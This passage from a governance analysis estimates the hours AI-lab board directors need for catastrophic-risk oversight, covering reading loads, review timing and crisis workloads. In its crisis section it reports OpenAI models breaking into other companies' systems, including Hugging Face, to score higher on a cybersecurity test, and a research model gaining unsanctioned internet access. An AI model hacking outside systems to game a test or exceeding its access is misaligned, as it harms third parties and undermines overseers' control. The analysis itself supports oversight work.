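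The low case fits within every benchmark, but only if the director has no other committee seat. Audit committee work takes about 67 hours a year, which would leave an average US director with 45 hours for catastrophic risk. The middle case only just fits within the hours directors of the largest banks work, and would not fit if ordinary board work took 150 hours instead of 130.

### Which input matters most

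How closely the director reads has the largest effect on the total. This table changes one input of the middle case at a time.

| Change to the middle case | Total hours |
|---|---|
| No change | 274 |
| Reading at 2 minutes a page | 239 |
| Reading at 5 minutes a page | 345 |
| A 20-page summary in place of each system card and general risk report | 204 |
| 4 releases a year | 246 |
| 8 releases a year | 302 |
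| 16 hours for learning, or for the crisis reserve | 250 |
| 100 hours for learning, or for the crisis reserve | 334 |

A director who reads everything slowly spends 141 more hours than one who reads summaries. Doubling the number of releases from four to eight adds only 56 hours. Extra releases add more time for directors who read more, since each one takes 14 hours for someone who reads the whole system card and five for someone who reads the summary.

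A director who spends 100 hours learning the subject might also read faster, at three minutes a page instead of five. In the middle case, the 60 extra hours of study would save about 70 hours of reading a year. The net saving would be larger in later years if the knowledge lasted, but AI methods change quickly, so some of it would not.

### Can directors manage with less reading?

Few directors of any company read every technical document behind a decision, for sensible reasons. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. Its contents list shows a four-page executive summary of findings, which a director could read in 12 minutes. The section on misalignment runs from page 17 to at least page 82. It rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

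This structure lets a director read selectively. The director could read the summary and the two pages on the limitations of the misalignment argument and the overall assessment of that risk, then pick one claim and read the full argument for it. The claim about covert capabilities takes nine pages, so all of this would take about an hour. If the director picked a different claim each time, managers could not predict which part of their argument the board would examine.

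An honest summary by managers can still hide a weakness, because the managers have already accepted the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that this section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other objections, it criticised the sample size, framing and question wording of a survey about model use. A director who read only the section's conclusion would not have seen these problems.

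An economist or statistician without deep knowledge of AI might have spotted a weak survey in an hour, if the papers included the details. By contrast, even Anthropic's staff did not notice the gap in the classifier for eleven months. The board could not have found it by reading, because finding it required testing the system.

Committee members can also divide the reading. If four members share the eight long documents in the middle case, each reading two in full and summaries of the other six, each member's total falls from 274 hours to about 220. The saving is modest because everyone still has to attend the meetings, learn the subject and be available in a crisis. Only one member would read each document in full, and the others would depend on that person's judgement.

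Alternatively, the board could check the process and leave the technology to staff. Directors would ask whether the tests took place, who disagreed with the conclusion and how managers responded. Anthropic's policy would help its board do this, because the board receives staff criticisms with each risk report, and staff can report breaches without going through the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a director read the summary and 20 pages of criticism for each long document, the total would be about 210 hours.

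Process checks work best when test results are clear, and results for frontier models are becoming less clear. In its February update, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August, according to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated and could no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. A board can confirm that staff followed every step of a procedure and still not know whether their final judgement was sound.

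Outside reviewers could supply that judgement, but under Anthropic's policy their comments may come too late. The company sends them a report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so the comments may arrive five weeks after the board gets the report. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews before the board sees a report, and the trust can already request a review at any time. Otherwise, a review is required only for a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes this as a very high bar.

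### When the hours come all at once

A yearly total doesn't show the worst problem, which is that a crisis can take many hours within a few days. OpenAI's committee had several such crises in 2026.

In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company announced on August 18 that it was slowing frontier training and moving resources to safety. The same day, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By September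 1 it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to put safeguards in place while it is still developing a model rated Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model. A committee that waited for the launch papers would therefore start its oversight after the danger had begun.

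OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the pause and the controls that followed, including safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. The guidelines on safety cases came out on September 28, during the pause. So the committee may have had to consider the incident, the conditions for resuming and a new standard of evidence within the same two weeks.

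The pause covered nine working days. A director who spreads the 404 hours of the middle case evenly over the year works about eight hours a week, or 13 hours in that period. Working half-time on the incident would take 36 hours, and the director would have to find the other 23 at short notice, probably by taking them from a main job or another board. Two such episodes would exceed the 40-hour reserve, and in a year like OpenAI's the reserve could become one of the largest items in the budget.

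Legal deadlines leave boards little room to wait for their next scheduled meeting. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Managers file those reports, but a board that wants to influence the response has to meet within the same period.

Directors' usual sources of information may also be changing. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The company disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A committee that relied on that team's papers would have needed to look beyond them to find out who was now writing them.

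There is some evidence that OpenAI's committee has done more than approve what managers sent it. Not For Private Gain cites Kolter's testimony, in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman, that the committee had used its power to delay model releases. The testimony doesn't show how long members spent on those decisions, or how many risky releases they had too little time to question.

### What specialists recommend

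Published advice on directors' hours is much easier to find for banks than for AI developers. Sir David Walker's 2009 review suggested that the chair of a major bank should probably give it around two-thirds of their time. That would be 1,200 hours in an 1,800-hour working year, well above our high case. A bank chair's hours cover the whole business, while our estimate covers only catastrophic risks. But bank directors can also rely on permanent supervisors who examine the bank's books, and AI developers have no close equivalent.

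Outside specialists who comment on AI developers tend to ask for better evidence and firmer rules rather than more of the directors' time. METR's objections are about the quality of an argument. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune that Anthropic's temporary slowdown was a good first step. But he wanted pacing that outsiders can predict and verify, and thought companies should use the extra time to build serious preventative controls.

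Some important questions would take a well-informed director little time to answer. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's six-week delay was real, or whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on other work anyway. Outsiders cannot tell, but a director could probably find out in an hour or two by comparing the training schedules from before and after the decision, as long as managers handed over both.
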